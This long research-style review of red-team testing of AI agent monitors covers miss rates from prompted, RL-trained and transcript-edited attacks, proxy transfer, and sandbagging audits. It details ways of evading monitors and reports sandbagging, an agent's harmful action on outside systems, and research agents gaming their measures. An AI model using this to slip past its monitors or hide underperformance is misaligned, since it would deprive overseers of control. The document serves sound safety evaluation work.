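An attacker who knows the design of a language-model monitor knows which model it uses, what it reads and what instructions it has. OpenAI varied a small part of this knowledge when it told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Outside testers can know far more. For three weeks in July and August 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had access to OpenAI's internal code and to the instructions and configuration of its internal monitor. They also interviewed about a dozen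 researchers and engineers, according to Rein and Kaufman (2026), *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They mainly studied how much agent activity the system covers and whether an agent could disable it, so they did not produce a miss rate. An adaptive test of the miss rate could use the same access.

An attacker that sees a monitor's verdicts gets feedback on particular attempts, which it can't get from the monitor's design alone. This feedback is much more useful if it includes a score for each attempt. If a monitor misses 0.2% of attacks, an attacker that learns only whether each one was flagged needs 500 attempts on average to get its first success, and all the failures before that look alike. With scores, it can tell which failures came closest. Verdicts from a proxy monitor (a substitute for the one under assessment) can also guide the search if the two monitors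 have similar weaknesses.

Red teams measure effort in units that suit the method, such as attempts, training runs, edits or rounds of human revision. Athalye and colleagues argue that evaluators shouldn't artificially cap an attacker's computing effort. In their view, a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second, if both fail equally often. The strongest attack tried by the developers of one image classifier left it with 32.8% accuracy. They had dismissed a more thorough attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to run that kind of attack, and accuracy fell to zero.

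This argument is less straightforward for a deployed agent, because repeated live attempts raise flags. A red team's effort can still represent hidden preparation, or pressure from a training process that penalises the agent whenever a monitor flags it. It might also make up for a weaker model's lack of ability, if a more capable model could find the same attacks without a long search. That is an assumption, though, because the more capable model might find different attacks.

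### What happened to defences for image classifiers

Researchers learned to insist on adaptive tests from a series of failures with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. By 2017 several groups had built detectors for such images, and these detectors are the closest precedent for monitors. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all of them.

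Two of the detectors were neural networks trained to recognise altered images of handwritten digits. Against an attacker unaware of them, they caught 98.5% and 98% of altered images that were not in their training data. They also recognised a variant of the attack that they had not trained on. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks with full knowledge of each detector. These succeeded every time, whereas a developer who ran only the first test would have reported a miss rate of 2% or less. The altered images had to differ from the originals only about 10% more than before.

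The next year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers claimed that their defences could withstand attackers with full access. Seven of the defences deprived the attacker of useful gradients, the calculations that show which small changes to an image would most affect the classifier's output. The standard attacks failed because they relied on gradients, and the developers mistook this failure for robustness. Athalye and colleagues used other search methods to defeat six of the seven completely and one partially. They could not refute the claims for the other two defences, which both trained the classifier on adversarial examples.

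Adaptive testing then became normal. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose developers tested them this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They nevertheless defeated all 13 recent defences they examined. Many developers had reused an attack that once beat another defence, without adapting it to their own. Better attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the developers' own, but no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences.

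Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. That conclusion now needs some qualification, because language models can carry out much of the search for an attack. People still choose which kinds of attack to try and notice when a search isn't making progress.

Several norms for evaluators came out of this work:

- State exactly what the attacker knows and may do, so that others can test the same claim.
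- Finish the defence before the final attack, and attack again after any change.
- Try several attacks on each item, and count the item as a failure if any of them works.
- Check that success rises when the attacker gets more freedom.
- Publish the attempts that failed, because a description of only the final attack doesn't show how anyone found it.

Not all developers of defences for language models followed these norms. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to retest 12 defences against harmful requests and hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although developers had originally reported success rates near zero for the majority.

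These figures are a poor forecast for agent monitors. An attacker with an image classifier's parameters can calculate how to change each pixel, and any image that fools the classifier counts as a success. An attack on an agent monitor is a long text record of a task, and the actions in it have to work in a real or simulated computer system, which leaves the attacker less freedom and makes the search slower. The history is better evidence about tests than about monitors, because competent people repeatedly ran an adaptive attack, saw it fail and wrongly concluded that the defense worked.

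### Four kinds of attack on a former OpenAI monitor

The most detailed adaptive test of an agent monitor comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Griffin and colleagues obtained a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production. The monitor was GPT-5.4, set to reason at length and given instructions from OpenAI. It read each transcript, including the reasoning trace, after the run had ended.

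The agent was Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Griffin and colleagues chose an open model so that they could train it further. The main tests used 30 pairs of main and side tasks in a cloud computing setting. The researchers varied only the source of the attacks and kept the monitor and tasks the same.

There were four kinds of attack:

- **Basic prompting.** The agent received written instructions to complete the side task. The red team had two such sets of instructions, both older than its access to this monitor. It had developed one of them against a different monitor.
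- **Optimised prompting.** People revised the instructions over two rounds, using feedback from a proxy monitor.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A copy of the agent went through further training that rewarded it for completing the side task without alerting a proxy monitor. The training used five of the six harmful side tasks.
- **Transcript editing.** Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeatedly revised the transcripts of successful attacks, again with feedback from a proxy.

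GPT-5.4, the target monitor, gave no feedback on any of these attacks. Griffin and colleagues repeated the measurements in a second setting, LinuxArena, where agents develop software.

| Kind of attack | Effort | Miss rate, cloud setting (95% interval) | Miss rate, LinuxArena (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompting | Plain instructions | 0.2% (0.0–1.2) | 0.0% |
| Basic prompting | Instructions from earlier work | 0.5% (0.0–1.9) | 0.0% |
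| Optimised prompting | Round 1 | 1.3% (0.0–3.1) | 0.0% |
| Optimised prompting | Round 2 | 6.4% (2.6–11.1) | 0.2% (0.0–1.1) |
| Reinforcement learning | 5,472 training runs | 5.1% (1.7–9.6) | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,887 training runs | 11.6% (5.8–18.5) | 0.7% (0.0–2.2) |
| Reinforcement learning | 16,445 training runs | 20.4% (11.7–29.7) | 0.4% (0.0–1.9) |
| Reinforcement learning | 21,839 training runs | 20.8% (12.5–29.6) | 0.2% (0.0–1.0) |
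| Transcript editing | No edits | 0.3% (0.0–1.7) | 0.0% |
| Transcript editing | 50 proposed edits | 18.7% (8.0–31.0) | 8.8% (3.7–14.1) |
| Transcript editing | 100 proposed edits | 23.0% (10.8–36.8) | 14.8% (8.8–21.2) |
| Transcript editing | 150 proposed edits | 22.7% (10.3–36.7) | 16.2% (9.4–23.6) |

The entries of 0.0% have no interval because resampling can't produce one from a result without misses.

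The range of miss rates for one monitor, from 0.2% to 23%, is also the main result of AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026). A red team that used only the two existing sets of instructions would have reported a miss rate of at most 0.5%, with an interval ending at 1.9%. The interval for the final reinforcement-learning attack starts at 12.5%. The first interval fairly describes the sampling error for those instructions, but it doesn't cover the uncertainty about which attack to use, which was much larger here.

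Reinforcement learning gives the clearest evidence that effort can raise the miss rate without any increase in the attacker's general ability. Training started from the agent's own weights and one of the basic sets of instructions, and raised the miss rate from 0.5% to 20.8%. The agent was less capable than the monitor throughout. A real attacker may not have this handicap, because agents in most deployments of leading models are at least as capable as their monitors, as Griffin and colleagues acknowledge. Training also raised the share of side tasks the agent completed from 75% to 83%, but this doesn't directly explain the higher miss rate, which counts only completed side tasks. A stricter measure that also counts flagged failures against the attacker still gives 17.5%.

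Transcript editing had the highest miss rate, 23.0%, but it's weaker evidence about the effect of the attacker's effort alone. The editor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a newer OpenAI model than the monitor's GPT-5.4, and it could also rewrite tool results, which an ordinary agent can't do. Nobody reran the edited commands. Instead, a language model judged whether they would still have completed the side task, so some of the transcripts the monitor missed might describe attacks that no agent could carry out.

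### Different attacks worked on different tasks

Reinforcement learning and transcript editing have similar overall miss rates, but the misses come from different tasks. The table shows results for the final version of each method on the five harmful tasks in the cloud setting that agents completed often enough to measure.

| Harmful task | Optimised prompting | Reinforcement learning | Transcript editing | Highest of the three |
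|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| B | 9.4% | 33.3% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| C | 8.3% | 22.2% | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| D | 8.5% | 16.7% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| E | 5.9% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Mean over tasks | 6.4% | 21.1% | 24.1% | 41.6% |

Researchers normally test image classifiers by trying several attacks on each image and keeping the most successful one. Doing the same for each task gives a miss rate of about 42%, well above the rate for any single method. In general, if m(a, t) is the miss rate of method a on task t, the average over tasks of the highest m(a, t) is at least as large as the highest average for any single method. An attacker that can tell which method suits a task will do better than the miss rates for individual methods suggest.

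The 42% is probably somewhat too high. Most of the cells are based on 18 to 45 transcripts, so picking the highest rate for each task favours lucky results. The figure also depends on transcript editing, which has the limitations already described. Without editing, the best method for each task gives 21.1%, no more than reinforcement learning alone. The result on task A still matters, because anyone who had tried only prompting and reinforcement learning would have found no misses there and might have concluded that the monitor handled that kind of harm well.

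### Why most attacks failed in the second setting

Most of the miss rates in LinuxArena are close to zero, but the red team had developed its prompts and trained its agent only in the cloud setting. The attacks had to carry over to a new monitor and a new setting at the same time, and they mostly didn't. The low miss rates therefore don't show that the monitor is better at supervising software development. Transcript editing, which worked directly on LinuxArena transcripts, reached a miss rate of 16.2% there.

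The agent was also worse at the harmful side tasks in LinuxArena, succeeding at 63% with the plain instructions and 47% after full training, compared with 79% and 83% in the cloud setting. This leaves fewer successful attacks to measure, though it can't directly explain the low miss rates.

Tests with a second monitor show that the attacks could still work in the new environment. Griffin and colleagues used Qwen 3.8 27B as a monitor with the same instructions. In LinuxArena, it missed 36.8% of the attacks from the second round of prompting and 34.5% of those from the third reinforcement-learning checkpoint. It missed a smaller share of each set in the cloud setting. Qwen also missed 8.3% of the attacks from the plainest instructions in LinuxArena, so it was a weaker monitor there from the start. Whether an attack carries over seems to depend on the combination of monitor and setting. A low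 miss rate after a change of setting is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is robust until someone has optimised attacks in the new setting.

### Reading a curve of miss rate against effort

A miss rate measured at one level of attacker effort can't show whether more effort would raise it. Evaluators can show this by plotting the miss rate against effort. Each kind of attack needs a separate graph, because training runs, proposed edits and weeks of a person's time have no common unit.

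For reinforcement learning in the cloud setting, the miss rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points per thousand training runs up to the first checkpoint, 1.2 up to the second and 1.6 up to the third. After that, it rose by less than 0.1 points per thousand. Extrapolating the latest slope from the third checkpoint would have predicted a final miss rate of about 29% instead of the actual 20.8%. Someone who stopped at the first checkpoint would have reported 5.1% and seen no sign of the curve levelling off.

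The flat stretch at the end may be the limit of what any attacker can achieve against the monitor, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

The last two estimates, 20.4% and 20.8%, have intervals about 17 to 18 points wide, so sampling error could easily hide a real rise or fall of several points.

The red team's first attempts at reinforcement learning either taught the agent nothing or made it worse. The published curve comes from the first training run that made any progress. If the team had given up earlier, it would have had a flat curve near 0.5%, which would have reflected its training set-up rather than the monitor. Developers of image classifiers made this mistake when they took a stuck gradient search as evidence that a classifier was robust.

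Between the third and fourth checkpoints, the miss rate against the Qwen monitor rose from 13.8% to 20.4%, while the rate against GPT-5.4 barely changed. For transcript editing, the last 50 proposed edits raised the miss rate against Qwen from 14.3% to 16.0%, while the rate against GPT-5.4 fell from 23.0% to 22.7%. The intervals overlap, so this is only suggestive, but we would expect this pattern if the search were still improving and its latest gains worked only on Qwen. If the feedback had come from GPT-5.4 instead of Qwen, the miss rate against GPT-5.4 might have kept rising.

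The curve for one kind of attack can't be used to predict how well an untried kind would do. Even if twenty more rounds of optimised prompting had left it at 6.4%, reinforcement learning and transcript editing would still have reached more than three times that figure.

The red team, Griffin and colleagues, had limited success for several weeks before they found three distinct ways to evade the monitor. A plot of their success against calendar time would have looked like strong evidence of a robust monitor until shortly before the curve rose.

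A simple model shows how little a month without success proves. If a red team has a fixed chance q of finding a new and effective kind of attack each week, the chance of finding none in w weeks is (1 − q)^w. Four weeks without success rule out, at the 95% level, only values of q above 53%, so the team could still have an even chance of success in the fifth week. After twelve weeks the limit is 22%, and reducing it to 5% takes 59 weeks. These figures are only a rough guide to real searches, where q changes as people learn from failures and run out of ideas.

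Athalye and colleagues suggest a better way to interpret a failed attack on an image classifier. An attack that can alter an image without limit should fool any classifier every time, so if it fails, something is wrong with the attack. Agent monitors have no natural equivalent of this test, but a developer could create one by planting a known weakness in a copy of the monitor and asking the red team to attack it without saying what the weakness is. If the red team misses the planted weakness, a flat curve for the real monitor is little evidence that the monitor is robust. If the team finds several planted weaknesses of different kinds and then fails on the real monitor, the flat curve is better evidence of robustness, at least to attacks on weaknesses like those.

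The quality of the search matters in the same way when developers train a monitor on attacks, as Merkelbach and Hobbhahn did. Tramèr and colleagues found that classifiers trained on weak attacks didn't resist stronger ones. A monitor retrained on weak attacks may therefore have a flat curve only because the red team is repeating the attack from training.

### Holding out the monitor

When evaluators hold out the monitor, the red team doesn't see the target monitor's verdicts in advance. This corrects for attacks that may exploit a quirk of the one monitor they were developed against, which makes that monitor's miss rate too high to predict how another would perform. Leaving out an attack generator corrects the opposite error, a miss rate that is too low because the monitor is fitted to the attacker's habits.

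The right test depends on what the developer expects attackers to know. If an agent could consult the real monitor, or if its training used that monitor's verdicts, the red team should have the same feedback. If those verdicts stay private, it is more realistic for the red team to develop attacks against a proxy and test them on a held-out monitor. The miss rate from that test is a lower limit on the miss rate for attackers with direct feedback, who can start from the attacks that worked against the proxy and improve them. Griffin and colleagues note that optimising against GPT-5.4 itself could have produced stronger attacks.

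"Held out" here means that the AISI red team lacked the verdicts of the target monitor, GPT-5.4. The team still knew a great deal about the monitor's design. It could read the monitor's instructions, and the Qwen proxy used the same ones. Part of the reinforcement learning used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the proxy. This corresponds to a limited-knowledge attacker in Carlini and Wagner's scheme. They simulated such an attacker in much the same way, by training a substitute detector like the original on separate data, attacking the substitute, and trying the results on the original.

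The AISI results allow a direct comparison between a proxy and the target. These are the miss rates at the highest level of effort for each method:

| Kind of attack | Qwen, cloud | GPT-5.4, cloud | Qwen, LinuxArena | GPT-5.4, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised prompting | 11.1% | 6.4% | 36.8% | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 20.8% | 30.3% | 0.2% |
| Transcript editing | 16.0% | 22.7% | 27.9% | 16.2% |

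Attacks developed against Qwen did not transfer consistently to the target monitor, which gave no feedback and uses a more capable model. In the cloud setting, optimised prompting became less effective against the target, but reinforcement learning didn't, and transcript editing had a higher miss rate than it had against Qwen. In LinuxArena, the attacks from prompting and reinforcement learning became almost completely ineffective. A developer that had only the Qwen results would have underestimated the risk from transcript editing in the cloud setting and greatly overestimated the risk from both attacks in LinuxArena. A proxy is useful for developing attacks, but these results give no consistent factor for converting its miss rate into the target's.

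### When training against one monitor weakens another

A developer might penalise an agent in training whenever one monitor flags its work as suspicious, and keep a second monitor out of training to check the result. This plan depends on the second monitor staying reliable. To test this, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming problems where it could pass the tests by cheating. They used six monitors, which were a weak and a strong language model, each with and without access to the reasoning trace, and two probes. In each run, the model gained reward for passing the tests and lost reward when one chosen monitor flagged its output as suspicious, while the other monitors gave no feedback.

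The researchers separated two ways a monitor can get worse. In the first, it scores cheating lower than before but still above honest work. A threshold set before training then misses more of the cheating, but a new threshold would fix most of the problem. In the second, the scores for cheating and honest work move closer together, so no threshold works well. The researchers measured this second problem with d′, the difference between the two mean scores divided by their standard deviation.

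In one run, the model trained against the weak monitor that could see its reasoning. d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 (AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810) for the strong monitor with the same access, which had given no feedback. The strong monitor still rated the cheating as suspicious, but it had begun to rate honest work as suspicious too, so a developer would have seen the problem mainly as false alarms. Both probes ended no better than guessing. They read the text through a frozen copy of the original model, so their decline came from changes in the text rather than changes inside the trained model.

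On average, training against a probe made the language-model monitors worse at separating cheating from honest work, but training against the strong language model seemed to make most of the other monitors better at it. The model trained against the strong language model seldom fooled it. These results come from a few dozen training runs of one small model in one programming environment, and the error bars are wide, so the size of any particular effect is uncertain. Still, they show that a monitor can lose accuracy even if it gave the attacker no feedback.

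A developer who relies on a held-out monitor therefore needs evidence that it stays accurate under the training actually used. This requires checking its scores on labelled examples of both harmful and harmless work, since fewer flags could result from either better behaviour or better concealment. Checking several times during training would catch a decline in accuracy earlier. But if the developer stops, restarts or adjusts the training in response, the held-out monitor influences which model the developer keeps, and each such decision makes it less independent of the training.

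## Red teams given more capability than the model they stand in for

An adaptive attack shows what a current model can do with knowledge, feedback and time, but developers also want to know what future models could do. The usual approach is to give a red team advantages that the future attacker won't have, hoping they make up for the red team's lesser ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which sets out ways to argue that a model is safe to deploy, explains that if an AI is better than the red team at getting past safeguards, the red team's failure is weak evidence that the AI would fail too.

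### Six ways to strengthen a red team

Evaluators have at least six ways to do this, and each adds to some of the four kinds of strength but not to others.

| Method | Skill at the harmful task | Concealment | Information | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Reveals existing skill | Reveals existing skill | No change | No change |
| Training on the attack objective | Higher on similar tasks | Higher against similar monitors | Some, through feedback | Higher |
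| More computation or attempts | Higher, within the model's range | Higher, within the model's range | Some, if attempts get verdicts | Higher |
| Inside knowledge of the monitor | No change | Better aimed, not better executed | Higher | No change |
| Human help | Up to the people's level | Up to the people's level | Whatever the people know | Higher |
| Using a weaker monitor | No change | No change | No change | No change |

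Refusals hide ability that the model already has. Removing them brings the red team up to the model's existing level and no further.

Training a model on the attack objective does make it a better attacker. AISI has invited research on training red teams with reinforcement learning, because tests otherwise depend on researchers thinking of the most effective attack themselves. However, the added ability doesn't always transfer to other settings. Griffin and colleagues trained an agent in the cloud setting, and it became better at harmful side tasks there, but its success rate fell from 54% to 47% in LinuxArena, where it hadn't trained.

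The value of extra attempts depends on how the red team uses them. AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors*, published in July 2026, reports an early experiment on a hard one-step coding task, with the same Anthropic model as attacker and monitor. One method made independent attempts and kept the least suspicious. The other repeatedly revised its best attempts using the monitor's feedback. Over three runs of 150,000 queries each, the independent attempts reached minimum suspicion scores of 14, 15 and 18 out of 100, while the guided search reached 3 every time, once in fewer than 5,000 steps. With a flagging threshold of 10, only the guided search would have found an attack that the monitor missed. Some of this may be luck, since the monitor's scores are noisy and AISI had not yet corrected for that.

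A red team can use inside knowledge to decide where to attack, but someone still has to produce an attack that works. Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks with OpenAI's code and monitor settings, which led to a 61-page internal report. The report covered the system as it stood on 21 July 2026 and left out changes already in progress, so this kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly. The knowledge may also give a red team no advantage over the future attacker, because an agent that does engineering work inside an AI company could come across some of the same files.

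People can supply variety and judgement that models lack. In *Monitoring benchmark/Semi-automated red-teaming for AI control*, 92% of the attacks elicited from Claude Opus 4.5 fell into the easiest technical category, which left most of the range of possible attacks untested. But AISI expects that agents may soon outperform human experts at many tasks, including producing attacks. A monitor that stops a human-assisted red team might then still fail to stop a misaligned agent.

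Using a weaker monitor widens the capability gap without changing the attacker. METR has found that the relative strength of agent and monitor affects how accurately the monitor detects side tasks. But using a weaker monitor as a substitute for a stronger attacker requires assuming that only the gap matters. The attacks are still limited to what a present-day model can produce, and a future model might produce others.

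### Where effort can replace skill

A real red team, which has a long but finite amount of time, is like a club chess player who can spend a year on each move against a grandmaster who has a few minutes. Unlimited time would be a worse comparison, because anyone who knows the rules could then in principle search every continuation and play perfectly.

In some positions, a year is enough for the player to find the same move as the grandmaster, though the grandmaster would find it faster. A forced checkmate in three takes five moves, counting both players' moves. With about 35 legal moves per position, there are roughly 35⁵, or 52 million, sequences to check. Checking one per second would take 20 months, but the player can rule out most of them at a glance and will certainly recognise checkmate.

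In other positions the player needs a plan whose benefit appears only twenty moves later. There are about 10⁶² sequences of that length, so the player has to stop the search early and judge which position looks best, which club players do badly. More time lets them look at more positions, but they judge each one just as badly.

Effort therefore replaces skill when the searcher can reach a good attempt and can recognise it. Red teams can usually tell easily whether an attempt succeeded at the harmful task, because a program checks the result. Judging how well the attempt was concealed is harder, because the red team relies on a proxy monitor's verdict, which may differ from the target monitor's. On a long task, one verdict also covers hundreds of steps and may not show which of them looked suspicious.

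Producing a good attempt can be the harder problem. If a model produces a certain kind of attack with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 150,000 attempts, the chance is 95% when p is one in 50,000 and 14% when p is one in a million. If the attack needs a technique the model can't carry out at all, p is zero and no number of attempts will help. A more capable model might manage it on the first try. Guided search improves the odds by building on partial successes, but only if some exist and score better than complete failures.

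### The upper-bound argument

A developer that has tested a monitor against a strengthened red team may want to argue as follows:

1. The red team is at least as strong as the future attacker in every respect that matters.
2. A stronger attacker is never easier to catch.
3. Therefore, the future attacker's miss rate will be no higher than the red team's.

Griffin and colleagues call this kind of argument conservativeness. The evaluators make several choices that should raise the miss rate, and rely on those choices to offset everything else they are unsure about. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it concerns the red team's true miss rate, which could be higher than the measured rate. The highest rate they measured was 23.0%, with an interval that reached 36.8%, so a careful developer would use about 37% as the bound.

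*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* lists the red team's superiority as an assumption, offers no reliable way to demonstrate it, and leaves open whether it can hold at all for sufficiently capable AI. It gives four reasons why the assumption might have been plausible in late 2024:

- A red team can learn from failed attacks, while a deployed AI would usually get caught.
- It can know things that the AI doesn't, such as the company's security procedures.
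- It can use tools that the AI lacks, such as a search engine.
- It can get help from weaker AI models that the evaluators trust.

These reasons have become weaker. Many agents now have search tools, and some work inside the companies whose procedures they aren't supposed to know. The reasons are also mostly about information and effort. Only the help from weaker models adds skill, and the paper presents it as a way to reduce, but not close, the gap with a much more capable AI.

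More information doesn't necessarily make up for a red team's lack of skill. Suppose an attack escapes a monitor only if the attacker chooses an approach the monitor handles badly and then carries it out without a visible mistake, and that success at each step is independent. A well-informed red team chooses well 80% of the time and executes cleanly 25% of the time, so the monitor misses 20% of its attacks. A future model with less information chooses well only 40% of the time but executes cleanly 90% of the time, so the monitor misses 36% of its attacks. The miss rate measured with the red team is therefore not an upper bound on the miss rate against the future model.

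The red team also has to want to find flaws. Finding a serious flaw can delay a product, so a red team that would benefit from an early release has a reason to search less thoroughly. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests basing part of the red team's pay on the flaws it finds, using people who own no shares in the company, and bringing in outside organisations.

### Whether the red-team model shows its full ability

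A test measures what the red-team model does, which may be less than it can do. Elicitation tries to close that gap. It can fail because the instructions are poor, the model refuses, or the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

Outright refusals are easy to count, but half-hearted attempts are harder to identify. If the model does badly at the harmful task, evaluators get fewer successful attacks and can see that something is wrong. But when it completes the task and hides it badly, evaluators still include the attack when they calculate the miss rate, which makes the monitor look better than it is.

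In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators can detect and undo deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. The researchers, from AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, split into two teams. One team prepared five models, of which three were benign and two were trained to imitate a much weaker model unless their input contained a particular trigger. The trigger let this team prove that the two models still had the ability they were hiding. The other team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing the triggers.

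This second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different instructions and apply deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly: Oak, one of the two sandbaggers. It gave each of the three benign models at least a 90% chance of sandbagging, and concluded that only Cedar, the other sandbagger, was fit for deployment. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly. It caught Cedar and cleared one benign model, but no longer identified Oak as a sandbagger.

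Recovering hidden ability worked much better than detecting that a model was hiding it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in both sandbagging models. The team ran out of time to try this on the one set of tasks where Oak underperformed, so the result for those tasks comes from analysis after the game. In that analysis, the training raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 for the password. Benign models sometimes improved too, by 10 points in a couple of cases, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back.

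Two other kinds of training were less reliable. Demonstrations from different tasks restored much of Cedar's ability, because Cedar underperformed on almost every task, but they barely helped Oak. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests nearly eliminated refusals but recovered no hidden ability, and most scores fell. Earlier studies had recovered hidden ability this way, often with training data much closer to the test tasks. A red team therefore can't assume that a model will do its best work once its refusals are removed.

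The successful method is difficult to use on the attacks that matter most because it requires correct demonstrations, which in a monitor test are attacks that the monitor misses. Evaluators may have some from earlier red teams, but none from a future model. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests training a model on a random half of the tests and measuring its ability on the other half. This should work for kinds of tasks that appear in both halves, but Oak's results suggest that it could fail for a kind that the evaluators never thought to include.

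Where there are no demonstrations, Taylor and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning, if the evaluators can judge the results reliably. But if the model underperforms consistently enough, there are no successes to reward. From the outside, the resulting failure looks the same as a training run that fails for ordinary technical reasons, as the first attempts by Griffin and colleagues did.

The game may have made sandbagging either harder or easier to detect than it would be in practice. The first team trained underperformance directly into the models, so there was no reasoning about it to read. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without such training, though they offer no strong assurance. But a model that underperforms for reasons of its own might resist retraining better than one trained to underperform until given a password. The game also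 had only one team of detectives, both sandbaggers in the final round came from the same original model, and all the tasks had clear right answers. Concealing an attack is a different kind of task, and nobody in the game tested whether a single demonstration would restore that skill.

Even perfect elicitation only brings out what the current model can do. It removes one reason the red team is weaker than the future attacker, but the difference in capability between the two models remains.

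### Whether a stronger attacker is always harder to catch

Extra capability could make a red team easier to catch. An ideal attacker would avoid this by not using any ability that gave it away, but real agents don't make ideal choices. If the added capability does make the red team's attacks more conspicuous, the future attacker may be weaker than the red team and still evade the monitor more often.

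Real incidents show the same gap between skill at harmful tasks and skill at concealment as tests of GPT-5 and Astra. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AI systems have recently hacked other companies while leaving plenty of evidence in their reasoning traces and logs. A red team built from such a model would be very capable at the harmful task but still easy to catch.

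Which model is harder to catch can also depend on the monitor. In the sandbagging game, the second team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, but its deception probe scores were strongly raised on many tasks. Oak's transcripts aroused some suspicion, but its probe scores didn't rise when it was underperforming. Evaluators therefore couldn't have used either model as an upper bound on how hard the other was to catch without specifying the detector.

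An agent may evade a monitor without any help. Griffin and colleagues cite a real incident in which an Anthropic agent, which no evaluator had given attack instructions, carried out a harmful action on outside systems. When Anthropic later ran its offline monitoring on the incident, it flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions with the reasoning trace included, and about 50% without it. One flagged action can be enough to expose a whole run, so the 1% figure doesn't mean the monitoring would miss 99% of such runs. The incident still shows that an agent can be hard to detect for reasons unrelated to any strength a red team would think to add.

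Griffin and colleagues also conclude that measured miss rates may not bound the true miss rate, even if evaluators could show that no other feasible attack would have given a different result. Real harmful behaviour doesn't have to resemble any attack that a red team would build.

### When a generous test is too generous

Griffin and colleagues point out that evaluators who make the red team as strong as they can face a dilemma. If they give it very large advantages, the miss rate will probably be high, and the developer can dismiss the result because no real agent would have had those advantages. If they give it smaller advantages, the miss rate may be reassuringly low, but they can't show that the advantages were large enough.

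For example, a developer that dislikes their 23.0% result can reasonably object that the editing model had powers that no ordinary agent has. But if the developer relies instead on the 0.5% from older attack instructions, it has to explain why a future agent would be no better at evading the monitor than a small open model following those instructions. AISI raises the same problem about its automated search, which uses feedback from the monitor in ways a deployed agent couldn't. It lists finding attacks that are both strong and realistic as an open research question.

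A partial remedy is to settle whether an attack is realistic before anyone knows the result. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* proposes that the red team run an attack only after a judge has heard objections from the team defending the safeguards and ruled the attack fair. A developer that has accepted an attack as fair will find it harder to dismiss a high miss rate. This doesn't help when the miss rate is low, because the judge can't know whether the approved attacks were strong enough.

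Another reply to the dilemma is that developers often don't need the absolute miss rate, because they may only want to know whether a new monitor is better than the old one. Suppose the red team's advantages make every monitor's miss rate three times what it would be against a real attacker. If the old monitor misses 30% of attacks in the test and the new one misses 12%, they would miss 10% and 4% against the real attacker. Developers can tell that the new monitor is better without knowing about the factor of three. The comparison works if the test is equally unrealistic for both monitors, but it doesn't show whether the better one is good enough.

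The comparison is reliable only if the red team's advantages affect both monitors in roughly the same way, which they may not. In Griffin and colleagues' cloud setting, the GPT-5.4 monitor did better than the Qwen monitor on prompted attacks, about the same on attacks from reinforcement learning, and worse on edited transcripts. The red team had developed these attacks mainly against Qwen, which should, if anything, have made Qwen look worse. The intervals are wide, and the true order may be the same for all three kinds of attack, but a developer that had tested only one kind would have been overconfident about which monitor was better. A ranking is more trustworthy if it holds across several kinds of attack and the red team has put equal work into attacking each monitor.

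### Training monitors against many automated attackers

A developer can also use strengthened attackers to improve the monitor. In *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026), Apollo Research argues that monitoring is unusually well suited to large spending on computation, and imagines spending $10 million to $100 million to build extremely good monitors for coding agents. Its reasons are that developers can generate almost unlimited data, that attackers and monitors can train against each other, and that progress can be measured with a score, which makes the work easier to hand to automated agents.

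The data come mainly from records of real coding agents. Apollo inserts failures into these records based on a library of more than 40 descriptions, some drawn from real incidents and others from theoretical concerns such as scheming. A program can check for some failures, but others need another monitor to label them, which risks circularity. To address this, Apollo gives the labelling monitor more information or computation than the deployed one, such as the attack strategy that produced the transcript.

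Automated red teams then attack the monitor, which trains on the results. The simplest attacker is a model with a library of strategies and a place to record what works. At full scale, Apollo would run hundreds of red teams against hundreds of separate monitor-building teams. The monitor would improve each round, while real agents would get no comparable chance to practise against it. Apollo hopes that, after enough rounds, no "off-the-shelf attacker" will find the monitor easy to evade. Merkelbach and Hobbhahn tried a small version of this idea when they trained a monitor against one attacker and tested it on six models.

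Most of this is still a plan. As of May 2026, fine-tuning monitors and combining the verdicts of several had produced clear improvements, but no more elaborate method, such as debate between two monitors, had beaten simple combinations. Existing test environments were not scalable enough. The automated research agents still regularly gamed their measures of success, and Apollo regards the agents' failures as uninformative because an agent may have been too weak to make a good idea work.

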